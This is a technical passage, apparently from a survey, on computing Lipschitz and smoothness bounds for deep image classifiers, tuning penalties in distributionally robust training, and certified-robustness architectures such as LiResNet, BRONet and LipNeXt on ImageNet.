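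Cutting the network loses the connections between pieces. Ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that if every piece is a single layer, the semidefinite programs return exactly the squared spectral norms, so the bound is the layer product again. Longer pieces lose less. For a random network of 60 layers with 60 units each, LipSDP in ten-layer pieces gave a bound of 24.7. GLipSDP, a later program that matched LipSDP's bounds on all the small networks, handled the 60 layers together and gave 3.4.

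The choice of multipliers also affects whether the bound is valid. Ul Abdeen and colleagues use one multiplier per unit because other researchers had found counterexamples to a version of LipSDP that used a full matrix of multipliers.

### Active units and local regions

LipSDP uses the weights but not the biases, so it can't account for which units are active at the same input. It therefore gives a bound of 2 instead of 1 for max(0, x − 1) − max(0, −x − 1), whose two units are never active together.

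Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP adds this missing information. It represents the state of each ReLU by a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses linear inequalities to link these variables to the input. A mixed-integer solver maximizes the size of the gradient over all combinations of states that an input can produce. For the example, it gives the correct value of 1.

Luo and colleagues describe LipMIP as exact for ReLU networks on a bounded region of inputs. It measures distance by the sum of the changes to all inputs or by the largest single change, not by Euclidean length. In the worst case, each unit that could be active or inactive doubles the number of combinations, so the method isn't feasible for a network with hundreds of thousands of such units.

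Restricting the input to a small region reduces the number of undecided units. Fast-Lip, which Weng and others published in the same year as CLEVER, first bounds the input to every unit over the region. It then sorts the ReLUs into always active, always inactive and undecided. The first two groups have fixed slopes. For the undecided units, Fast-Lip takes the worst combination of states separately for each coordinate of the gradient, which is fast but can combine states that no single input produces together.

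When x lies between 2 and 4, both units in the function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) are active, so their slopes cancel and the local bound is 0. LipSDP with its usual slope limits still gives 1, because its bound must also hold for x between 0 and 1, where the function has slope 1.

### One layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani combine local information with a way of solving the semidefinite program in small steps. The large matrix in LipSDP has nonzero blocks only for neighboring layers, so it is possible to check its eigenvalue condition from the input to the output, one layer at a time. A summary matrix carries everything the later layers need to know about the earlier ones. At each layer, the method goes through three steps:

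1. Use the summary matrix to bound how fast the input to each unit can change as the network's input changes.
2. Multiply this bound by the radius of the region to find the range of values each unit can receive, and narrow the limits on its slope. A ReLU whose input stays positive has a slope of exactly 1.
3. Choose the multipliers for the layer by solving a small semidefinite program that contains only the weights of this layer and the next, then update the summary matrix.

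The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. Choosing the multipliers in steps loosens the bound, because the method fixes them before it reaches the later layers. Checking the condition in steps does not loosen it. An earlier global version, ECLipsE, gave a bound of 10.6 for the random network of 20 layers with 40 units, while LipSDP gave 3.2.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the local method on random networks with up to 70 layers of 120 ELU units. The region was a ball of radius 1 around one input with five coordinates. They compared the most accurate variant with LipSDP in ten-layer pieces. These are some of the results:

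| Layers × units | Product | LipSDP in pieces | Time | Local method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 100 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 443 | 625 s | 0.00005 | 661 s |
| 60 × 60 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 24.7 | 728 s | 55.2 | 285 s |
| 60 × 80 | 7.4 × 10¹¹ | 802 | 1,268 s | 1,253 | 505 s |
| 60 × 120 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 360 | 1,395 s | 0.00000009 | 928 s |
| 70 × 120 | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | 32,328 | 1,604 s | 4,764 | 1,431 s |

LipSDP used three processor cores, while the local method used one. A third variant, which replaces the semidefinite programs with formulas, took 3.4 seconds on the largest network, but its bound was 2.8 × 10⁷.

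The improvements by factors of millions or billions come from comparing a local bound with a global one. They show that these random networks are almost flat around the chosen input, which LipSDP's bound can't reflect because it must hold for all inputs. Where the network wasn't provably flat, the local method was sometimes worse than LipSDP applied in pieces. For 60 layers of 60 units, the local bound was 16 times as large as GLipSDP's global bound.

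The local bounds tend to be either tiny or close to the global bounds, probably because the local method uses its results for earlier layers to compute the later ones. Narrow ranges in the early layers fix most of the slopes and keep the later ranges narrow, while wide ranges make the later bounds grow, which leaves more slopes undecided.

The same jump occurs when the region shrinks. In a random network with 30 layers and 128 leaky ReLU units per layer, the slope at the center was 0.0015 and the layer product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The local bound was 938,200 for a ball of radius 1 and 84,710 for radius 0.2, but only 0.009 for radius 0.04. A local bound can come close to the actual slope when the region is small enough, but the certificate can't extend beyond that region, however large the margin.

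The only trained networks in these experiments classified MNIST digits and had three hidden layers of 128 units. Xu and Sivaranjani trained one of them with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian and computed certificates for 20 images. The average certified radius was 6.14 times the radius from the layer product. This improvement is far smaller than those on deep random networks.

### How far this is from ResNet-50

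None of these experiments gives a useful bound for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. AlexNet is the largest ordinarily trained network among them, and its SeqLip value is unproven and too large to be useful. The ImageNet results from ul Abdeen and colleagues are for networks trained to satisfy a Lipschitz constraint.

Working one layer at a time solves the problem of depth but not that of width, because the summary matrix has as many rows and columns as the layer has units. For the first layer of ResNet-50, it would have about 6.4 × 10¹¹ entries and take up 5 terabytes at 64-bit precision. Widening the 70-layer networks from 60 to 120 units raised the running time of the most accurate variant from 131 to 1,431 seconds. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. The matrices might be much smaller if the method exploited the repeated structure of convolutions.

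Even with unlimited computing power, the full semidefinite program might not give a useful bound for ResNet-50. In Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks, it lowered the product bound by a factor of about 1.5 per activation layer, and this factor was nearly the same at 15 layers as at 70. If it also held for the 49 ReLU layers of ResNet-50, the bound would fall by a factor of about 4 × 10⁸ in total, from 10²⁷ to about 2 × 10¹⁸ before training and from roughly 10⁴² to about 2 × 10³³ after training.

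The Lipschitz bound on the whole score vector has to fall to about 900 to certify a change of one brightness step in one color value at a margin of 5. This would require tightening the bound by a factor of about 3 per activation layer before training and about 6 after it. These figures indicate only the size of the task, because random, fully connected networks are a poor model of a trained ResNet. Local bounds could do better around particular images, but only if the ranges in the early layers are narrow enough to fix most of the activation slopes.

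### Slopes and curvature

SeqLip, LipSDP, LipMIP and ECLipsE-Gen-Local bound how fast a network's outputs change, not how fast its gradient changes. LipMIP applies only to ReLU networks, which generally have no finite smoothness constant. LipSDP and ECLipsE-Gen-Local also work with smooth activations, but they use only the limits on an activation's slope, not how fast the slope changes.

Their results can still improve a smoothness bound by replacing the products of norms in Entesari and colleagues' formula.

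For a ResNet-50 with smooth activations, a gain of 1.5 per activation layer would lower the estimated smoothness bound before training from 3 × 10⁵³ to roughly 2 × 10³⁶. With the curvature of the loss included, γ would still have to exceed about 5 × 10³⁶, far too large for robust training to differ from ordinary training.

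## Training with a tuned penalty when the bound is unusable

Setting γ as large as the smoothness bound requires for a network like ResNet-50 would amount to ordinary training, because the adversary could barely change the images. Suppose the loss gradient has length 1 and the penalty is γ times half the squared distance. Even if γ only had to exceed 10²⁷, the size of the Lipschitz bound before training, the adversary could move an image by only about 10⁻²⁷.

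A steeper loss wouldn't help. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the loss gradient of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The absolute values of the gradient's entries added up to 3,013 on average. Its Euclidean length can't exceed that sum, so the average perturbation would still be shorter than about 10⁻²³.

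Useful robust training needs a much smaller γ. The usual test on ImageNet lets an attacker change every color value by up to 4/255, and a perturbation that changes every value by the full amount has length 6.1. For the adversary to move that far, γ would have to be between 1 and a few thousand, depending on how the gradient is spread over the image. Practitioners therefore choose γ by experiment and give up the proof that the inner search finds the worst perturbation.

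### How Sinha and colleagues chose γ

For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set γ to 0.04 times the average length of an image (9.21), or about 0.37. Their network had three convolutional layers with ELU activations and one dense layer. Their penalty was γ times the squared distance, which has a curvature of 2, so the penalized loss is strongly concave at an image if the loss curves upward there at a rate below 2γ, or about 0.74. The loss met this condition at 98% of the training images. When they halved γ, the condition failed for more than 10%, and they wrote that they no longer had guarantees.

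Strictly, the guarantee did not hold at the larger γ either, because the theorem needs the condition to hold everywhere, and it failed at about 1,200 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. If the search missed 5 units of loss at each of these images, the computed certificate would be too low by 0.1, which is about the entire loss of a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9.

A γ derived from a layer-by-layer bound would have been far larger than the one Sinha and colleagues used. Singla and Feizi's bound for an adversarially trained four-layer sigmoid network on MNIST was 343,582. A bound of that size on the loss would put γ above 170,000, nearly half a million times Sinha and colleagues' value.

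With γ at 0.37, the penalty-trained network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly and withstood multi-step attacks better than networks trained with the other methods tested. The methods differed less with the smaller γ. Against large perturbations, the penalty-trained network did worse than the others.

Sinha and colleagues also trained networks with a range of values for the penalty γ and attacked them all with the same adversary. Lowering γ made the networks more robust, but with diminishing gains. They see this as consistent with their theory, because the inner search becomes unreliable at small γ. The same pattern would appear if the networks were approaching the limit of what they could learn, so it is weak evidence for their explanation.

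The factor of 0.04 is a setting for one dataset at one scale, because multiplying it by the average image length adjusts γ in the wrong direction when the scale changes. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every squared distance would be 65,025 times as large, and γ would have to shrink by that factor to allow the same perturbations. The rule would make γ 255 times as large.

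### Why checking curvature at the data points is not a proof

The search starts at the training images and stays near them if γ is large, so the curvature there is relevant evidence. A failed check proves that the penalized loss isn't concave, but the loss may still be non-concave a short distance from the images even if the check passes.

One example is the loss (1/100) · ln(1 + e^(100(z − 0.1))), a sharp softplus that is almost flat up to z = 0.1 and then rises with a slope of about 1. Gradient ascent starts at z = 0, and the penalty is γz²/2 with γ = 2. The curvature of the loss at 0 is about 0.005, roughly 400 times smaller than γ, so this example passes the check. Gradient ascent stops almost immediately and gains practically nothing. But at z = 0.5 the loss is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.25, so the true gain is 0.15. The smoothness constant of this loss is 25, and a γ above 25 would rule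 out a second peak.

Turning the check into a proof would require a bound on how fast the second derivatives change over the whole region the search might reach, and such bounds grow even faster with depth than smoothness bounds do.

The check is also harder on large images. For a single ResNet-50 input, the matrix of second derivatives has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries. Iterative methods can estimate its largest eigenvalue without storing the full matrix, but they approach that value from below, so an image could pass the check when it should fail. The check is still useful for spotting a γ that is clearly too small.

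### Choosing a penalty by experiment

A typical search for a penalty has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of values, usually spaced by a constant factor.
2. Train a separate network with each value.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on unaltered images and under attack, using validation images kept out of training.
4. Pick the value with the best compromise, and report its results on test images that played no part in the choice.

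The second step takes a lot of compute for large models. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed about a week on eight GPUs for one run with Swin-B, a vision transformer, even though they started from a trained network. Trying five values would take more than a month on the same hardware. Choosing the budget ρ raises the same problem, and *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) leaves finding efficient methods to future research.

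The third step depends on the strength of the attack. In tests of ordinarily trained networks by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, a ten-step gradient attack left Swin-B at 2.77% accuracy and ResNet-50 at 0.25%. AutoAttack reduced both to zero. On the images where the ten-step attack on ResNet-50 had failed, the absolute values of the gradient summed to only 0.03 on average, compared with 3,021 on the others. The attack probably failed there because it had almost no gradient to follow. Someone who tuned a penalty against the weaker attack might therefore choose a network that masks its gradients over one that is robust. AutoAttack makes this mistake less likely, but high accuracy against it doesn't prove that a network is robust.

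### How much the choice matters

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, replaced the inner search with a penalty of λ times the average squared length of the loss gradient. To a first approximation, this corresponds to γ = 1/(2λ) when the cost is half the squared distance. They tried three values of λ and measured accuracy on test images with salt-and-pepper noise in 1% of the pixels.

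| λ | Approximate γ | CIFAR-10 with noise | CIFAR-100 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | infinite | 84.1% | 51.9% |
| 0.004 | 125 | 87.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.016 | 31 | 87.9% | 64.1% |
| 0.064 | 8 | 86.2% | 62.6% |

Increasing λ by a factor of 16 changed accuracy by at most 2 points, while leaving out the penalty lowered it by 2 to 12 points, so an approximate value was good enough here. Kwon and colleagues used λ = 0.004 in their main experiments, although 0.016 worked better. Using 0.004 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about one point on both datasets.

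We can infer little about attacks from these results, because random noise rarely points in the few directions in which a network is fragile. The theorem behind the penalty also assumes a continuous gradient, but the networks used leaky ReLU, whose gradient is discontinuous. Kwon and colleagues remark that the theorem can be relaxed to cover ReLU, but they don't prove it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Few Data to Unseen Domains Flexibly Based on Label Smoothing*, trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers to recognize defects in photographs of magnetic tiles. They varied γ around 0.001, and accuracy was the same to one decimal place for every value they tried.

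However, γ ranged only from 1/1,100 to 1/900, or about 10% in either direction. At such a small γ, the penalty also has little influence on the search. The size of the perturbation probably depends mostly on the number and length of the ascent steps, which Wang and colleagues tuned separately for each network. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if γ changed by a factor of 10.

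The method avoids the deep network's smoothness constant in one respect. It measures a perturbation by the change in the features, the numbers that enter the final layer. As a function of these features, the loss is the cross-entropy of a linear layer, so its smoothness constant is at most half the squared spectral norm of that layer's weights. This bound is quick to compute, even for ResNet-50.

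Wang and colleagues use a cruder bound, the sum of the lengths of the classes' weight vectors times the longest of them, and their theorem requires γ to exceed it. With five classes and γ = 0.001, weight vectors of equal length would each have to be shorter than about 0.014. With the default starting weights of PyTorch, the software they used, each would be about 0.58 long and the bound would be about 1.7. The condition therefore almost certainly failed in their experiments. Even if it held, the guarantee would cover only changes to the features, and extending it to changes to the image would again require a Lipschitz bound for all the earlier layers.

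### Penalizing the gradient

A smoothness constant also gives an upper bound on the surrogate that needs no inner search. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, train networks to minimize this upper bound directly:

ℓ(x) + (λ/2) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖², with λ = 1/(γ − C).

Here C is the smoothness constant of the loss. Finlay and Oberman point out that users don't need to know C, because the λ they tune absorbs the unknown constants.

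Tuning λ directly makes the method practical but leaves the guarantee undefined. Every λ gives a valid bound at the penalty γ = C + 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and C = 10, the penalty is 20, and the adversary can still change the data meaningfully. If the best provable upper bound on C is 10⁵⁴, the proven guarantee applies only at a penalty of about 10⁵⁴, where the adversary can hardly change the data.

The same constant appears in the theory of small budgets. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, showed that for a broad class of losses, training against a Wasserstein ball becomes equivalent to training with a gradient penalty as the ball shrinks. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the worst-case average loss is the sum of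 the ordinary average loss, the radius δ times an average gradient norm, and an error of order δ². They assume a uniform bound on the second derivatives of the loss. The larger this bound, the smaller δ must be for the error to be negligible.

Computing the penalty exactly requires differentiating the gradient itself, which Finlay and Oberman considered too slow for large networks. They approximate its squared length by

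((ℓ(x + h · d) − ℓ(x))/h)²,

where d is the unit vector in the direction of the gradient and h is a small step. This let them train robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, about 50% longer than ordinary training.

Finlay and Oberman also calculated a robustness bound for each image, but they estimated its constants from samples, using the same extreme value method as CLEVER. They describe the result as a heuristic measure.

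Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used the exact penalty on ImageNet. Their training loss was

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, ε = 4/255 is the largest change to any color value, and σ = 0.225 converts this change to the scale of the normalized images. The product of ε/σ and the gradient norm is a first-order estimate of how much such an attack can raise the loss. For Swin-B, the results under AutoAttack were:

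| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty achieved over 90% of the robustness of adversarial training at 4/255, without showing the network any altered images. This is strong evidence that the gradient at ordinary images matters, and that this network's loss doesn't curve too sharply around most ordinary images.

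The penalty was much less successful with ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues copied a trained ResNet-50, replaced the copy's ReLU activations with GELU, and trained both versions with the same settings. The GELU network became about as accurate and robust as it does with adversarial training. In the ReLU network, accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply and robustness barely rose. A different penalty weight might have suited the ReLU network better, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble, since a ReLU network can be flat at every training image and still rise steeply beyond a nearby kink.

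Finlay and Oberman, however, reported that their version was competitive with adversarial training, and their CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU. Their finite step may be part of the reason, because it can cross a kink that the exact gradient doesn't reflect.

### Penalizing curvature, changed predictions and layer norms

A method called CURE, short for curvature regularization, penalizes changes in the gradient:

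ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ℓ(x + h · d) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

Here d is a unit vector close to the gradient direction. CURE computes d from the signs of the gradient's entries. This penalty is the closest in this section to the smoothness constant, because the change in the gradient divided by h is the ratio that defines the constant, evaluated at one pair of points.

The ratio at one pair of points is only a lower bound on the smoothness constant. For example, the loss z₁ + 50z₂² has a smoothness constant of 100, but its penalty at the origin is zero because the gradient there points along z₁, and moving in that direction doesn't change the gradient. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 independent directions, and CURE tests one per image at each training step.

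TRADES penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities p:

ℓ(x) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x′)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of pᵢ(x) · ln(pᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x′)). For example, if a perturbation lowers the probability of one of two classes from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.23. The second term does not depend on the correct label, so it does not penalize a network that gives the same wrong probabilities for x and x′. The ordinary loss penalizes those errors, and β sets the balance between accuracy and stability.

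TRADES targets the stability of predictions, which is what a certificate for an individual image guarantees. But it relies on gradient ascent to find the maximum divergence, and if the search misses it, the penalty is too small. The search has to start from a random point near x, because at x itself the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient vanishes.

Spectral-norm regularization penalizes the layers instead of the loss surface:

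ℓ(x) + (λ/2) · (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + … + ‖W_k‖²).

A penalty on the layers' norms controls quantities that appear in a proven bound, so multiplying the norms after training gives a valid Lipschitz constant. That constant may still be too large to be useful. In a plain network of fifty layers, norms of 1.1 give a product of 117, but norms of 1.5 give 6 × 10⁸. Batch normalization can also undo the effect of reducing the norms, and a ReLU network still generally has no finite smoothness constant.

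### Training with a fixed radius

The unusable bound doesn't force anyone to tune γ. Most robust training on ImageNet has no γ at all, because it uses a fixed radius ε and looks for

the maximum of ℓ(x + u) over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε.

The radius is easier to interpret than a penalty coefficient because it specifies which perturbations the training is meant to cover. García Trillos and García Trillos also note that, without convexity, training with a fixed penalty coefficient and training with a fixed radius may have different solutions.

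However, fixing the radius doesn't solve the inner search problem, because the function is generally not concave. For Euclidean distance, the argument that justifies γ > L also gives a condition on the radius, ε < s/(2L), where s is the length of the loss gradient at x and L is the smoothness constant of the loss.

1. Within the ball, the gradient can change by at most L · ε, so its length is always at least s − L · ε. This is more than L · ε, so the gradient is never zero and the search can only come to rest on the boundary.
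2. At a resting point u, the gradient points straight outward, so it equals μ · u for some number μ. Since u has length ε, μ is greater than L.
3. Subtracting (μ/2) · ‖u‖² from the loss therefore gives a strongly concave function whose gradient is zero at u, which makes u its only maximum.
4. No other point in the ball has a larger penalty term than u, so none has a higher loss either.

The search can then stop only at the true maximum. But with L = 10⁵⁴ and s = 1, this guarantee requires a radius below 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Fixing the radius saves the user from choosing γ, but the proof no longer applies at a useful radius, just as it doesn't at a useful γ.

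For an ordinary network as large as ResNet-50, the bound is too large for this proof to certify any useful level of robustness. Other certificates remain possible if one constrains the layers or adds noise to the inputs.

### Adjusting the multiplier automatically

Primal-dual methods replace a hand-tuned weight with a target and adjust the weight during training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents one called DALE. It minimizes the loss on perturbed images while trying to keep the loss on unaltered images below a limit ρ (here a limit on the loss, not the radius of a Wasserstein ball). A multiplier ν sets the weight of the unaltered images, and after each step the method updates it:

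ν ← max(0, ν + η · (loss on unaltered images − ρ)),

where η is a small step size. If the network does too badly on unaltered images, their weight rises, and otherwise it falls.

The user still has to choose ρ. In Robey's experiments on CIFAR-10, raising it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and increased robustness, for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. A limit on the loss is easier to interpret than a weight, but the user still has to balance accuracy against robustness. DALE searches for perturbations with Langevin steps, which are gradient steps with added random noise. The noise can help the search leave a flat spot or a low peak, but a limited number of steps doesn't guarantee that it finds the highest peak.

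The same idea can set γ for a chosen Wasserstein budget. The duality formula minimizes γ times the budget plus the average surrogate, and its slope in γ is the budget minus the average transport cost. The update is therefore

γ ← max(0, γ + η · (average transport cost − budget)).

In the earlier one-variable example with a budget of 0.005, this update settles at γ = 20, above the smoothness constant of 10, so the result has a certificate.

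In a deep network, the update may settle at a γ far below any proven constant. It adjusts γ to match the size of the perturbations the search has found to the budget. If the search keeps missing a higher maximum, the update can't correct for it, and the certificate computed at the final γ may be too low.

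## Certifying deep networks by constraining layers or adding noise

Researchers can get a useful certificate for a deep network in two ways. They can design or train the network so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants stays close to the network's true constant, or they can average its output over random noise, which limits slope and curvature regardless of the layers. Both methods work on ImageNet. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

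### Layers that preserve length

Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm would reduce the product of the norms to 1, but it would also shrink most signals. If each layer preserves length in one direction and halves it in the others, fifty layers can shrink a typical difference between two images by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the margins shrink with it.

An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1. It preserves the length of every vector, so it has no most-stretched direction that could fail to line up with the next layer's. The product bound of 1 is therefore exact for a chain of orthogonal layers.

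The activations should preserve length too, but ReLU doesn't, because it sets negative numbers to zero. Most of these networks instead use MinMax, which sorts the numbers in pairs, so that (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2). MinMax has a kink where the two numbers are equal, so a network built from it generally has no finite smoothness constant. An activation that acts on each number separately can't be both smooth and length-preserving unless it is a straight line, because preserving all small differences requires a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, and a continuous slope can't jump between the two. These networks therefore get their certificates from the Lipschitz constant and don't meet the condition on γ.

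Ordinary gradient steps would destroy orthogonality, so most methods train an unconstrained matrix and compute an orthogonal one from it. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutions in 2021, turns any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). In two dimensions, A has one free number a, and the transform gives a rotation by 2 · arctan(a), which is 90 degrees for a = 1.

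Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a formula that reflects vectors instead:

W = I − 2P, with P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P projects onto the span of V's columns. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P and W² = I − 4P + 4P² = I. Since W is symmetric, WᵀW = W² = I, so W is orthogonal. For example, if V has the single column (1, 1), W turns (a, b) into (−b, −a). For a convolution, the method applies the formula to each of the small Fourier matrices.

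Two older constructions are only approximately orthogonal. SOC approximates a matrix exponential with the first terms of an infinite series, so its layers can stretch some vectors slightly. LOT approximates a matrix square root by Newton's method. Lai and colleagues found that with some starting weights the result wasn't orthogonal even in 64-bit arithmetic.

A residual layer can also have a constant of 1 without being orthogonal. Meunier and colleagues' version computes

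x − 2Aᵀσ(Ax)/‖A‖²,

where σ is ReLU. Its Jacobian is I − 2AᵀDA/‖A‖², where D contains the slopes of the units, all between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of AᵀDA lie between 0 and ‖A‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. With a single input and A = 1, the layer computes −|x|. The "1 plus" rule would give this layer a constant of 3.

### Training on the certified margin

GloRo, short for "globally robust", leaves the layers unconstrained and puts the Lipschitz bound into the training loss. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced it in 2021. Let j be the class with the highest score fⱼ. GloRo adds an artificial class with the score

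max over i ≠ j of { fᵢ + ε · Kⱼᵢ },

where ε is the radius to certify and Kⱼᵢ bounds how fast the gap between classes j and i can change. Kⱼᵢ is the product of the constants of all layers before the last, times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer. This is never worse than using √2 times the bound for the whole score vector. If the artificial class wins, the network declines to certify its prediction.

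Suppose the top score is 5, a rival scores 4, and ε is 0.14. The artificial class scores 4.42 when Kⱼᵢ = 3, so the certificate holds, but it scores 5.4 when Kⱼᵢ = 10, and the certificate fails. Training treats the artificial class as one more wrong answer, so widening the margin or reducing the Lipschitz bound can lower the loss.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, the later version of *Scaling in Depth*, found a weakness in this loss when there are many classes. It pushes away only the closest rival class, which keeps changing. Early in training on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their EMMA loss raises the score of every wrong class i by εᵢ · K before computing the cross-entropy, where K is the bound for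 the gap between i and the correct class. εᵢ is the radius the network can already certify against class i, capped at ε. An image that the network still gets wrong therefore contributes an ordinary loss, and the loss requires more robustness as the network improves. With their new architecture, EMMA raised certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 28.8% to 30.3%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 66.2% to 66.3%.

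### The linear residual block

The new architecture, LiResNet, removes the looseness of the "1 plus" rule. Its residual block is

x + Conv(x),

with no activation inside the branch. The sum is itself a convolution, whose filters are those of the branch with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can then estimate the norm of the whole block directly. If the branch computes −0.5x, the standard rule gives 1.5, while the direct calculation gives the correct 0.5. MinMax activations between the blocks make the network nonlinear.

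A plain convolution can represent exactly the same functions, so it may seem that the block adds nothing. But starting from the identity makes deep networks easier to train, as the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 show:

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Standard residual blocks | Linear residual blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
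| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Hu, Zou and colleagues used the same loss for all three, so the difference comes from the architecture. Linear blocks were the only design that improved with depth, though the gain from 6 to 18 blocks was just 1.1 points. They also tried transformers with attention layers modified to have a Lipschitz constant, but the bounds were loose and the results were not competitive.

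### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

With LiResNet, they reported the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, meaning certificates that involve no sampling. The network classified 45.6% of the validation images correctly and certified 35.0% at radius 36/255, or about 0.14. Certifying all 50,000 images took less than a minute. Later networks improved on this:

| Network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
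|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated training images | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion weights | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 57.0% | 41.2% |

BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network with block reflector layers, has 86 million weights. The reflector layers contributed little of its improvement over a LiResNet with 35.3% certified accuracy. A new loss function added 1.3 points, while a length-preserving pooling layer and the reflector layers added 0.5 each. The loss gives less weight to images that already have large margins, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't make every margin large. At a radius of 108/255, BRONet certified 19.6% of the images, or 21.6% with two million generated images added to its training data.

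*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made it practical to train much larger networks by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. Each update multiplies a weight matrix by the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and this exponential is always orthogonal. When A is small enough, the method approximates the exponential with the first three terms of its series, I + A + A²/2, which stretch vectors by less than one part in a million. These errors accumulate, so the method replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

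LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and lets orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

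Larger networks had higher certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. But adding weights is an inefficient way to gain certified accuracy. The 2-billion-weight LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, which has less than a twentieth as many weights.

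These networks lose a lot of ordinary accuracy. The vision transformer Swin-B kept 77.20% even with adversarial training, while the best LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. The loss comes from demanding a large margin relative to the network's Lipschitz constant. Limiting the constant alone doesn't force it, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the constant 1 without changing any prediction. When Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.0%, and it certified 22.4% of the images at radius 1.

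The certified radii are also small. The usual attack on ImageNet can change every color value by 4/255. Changing them all by that much moves the image 43 times as far, in Euclidean distance, as a radius of 36/255.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 also limits how much the average loss can rise within a Wasserstein ball, to at most 1.41 times the root-mean-square distance that the adversary moves the images. But the loss is high even before the images are moved. A margin of 0.2 is enough to certify a radius of 36/255, but if the correct class leads all 999 others by only that much, the cross-entropy is 6.7, compared with 6.9 for a uniform guess. Multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss but raises the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

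### Smoothness from noise

Averaging the loss ℓ(x) over Gaussian noise added to the input gives even a ReLU network a finite smoothness constant. The averaged loss is E[ℓ(x + z)], where the noise z has standard deviation σ in every input value. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, show that if ℓ always lies between 0 and M, the averaged loss has a smoothness constant of at most 2M/σ², whatever the network's architecture and weights.

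The proof moves the derivatives from the network to the noise:

1. Write the averaged loss as the integral of ℓ(t) · p(t − x) over all t, where p is the density of the noise. Now x appears only in p, which has derivatives of every order, so ℓ itself can have kinks or even jumps.
2. Differentiate twice along a direction v of length 1. The result is E[ℓ(x + z) · (u² − 1)]/σ², where u is the component of the noise along v, divided by σ. This u is a standard normal variable.
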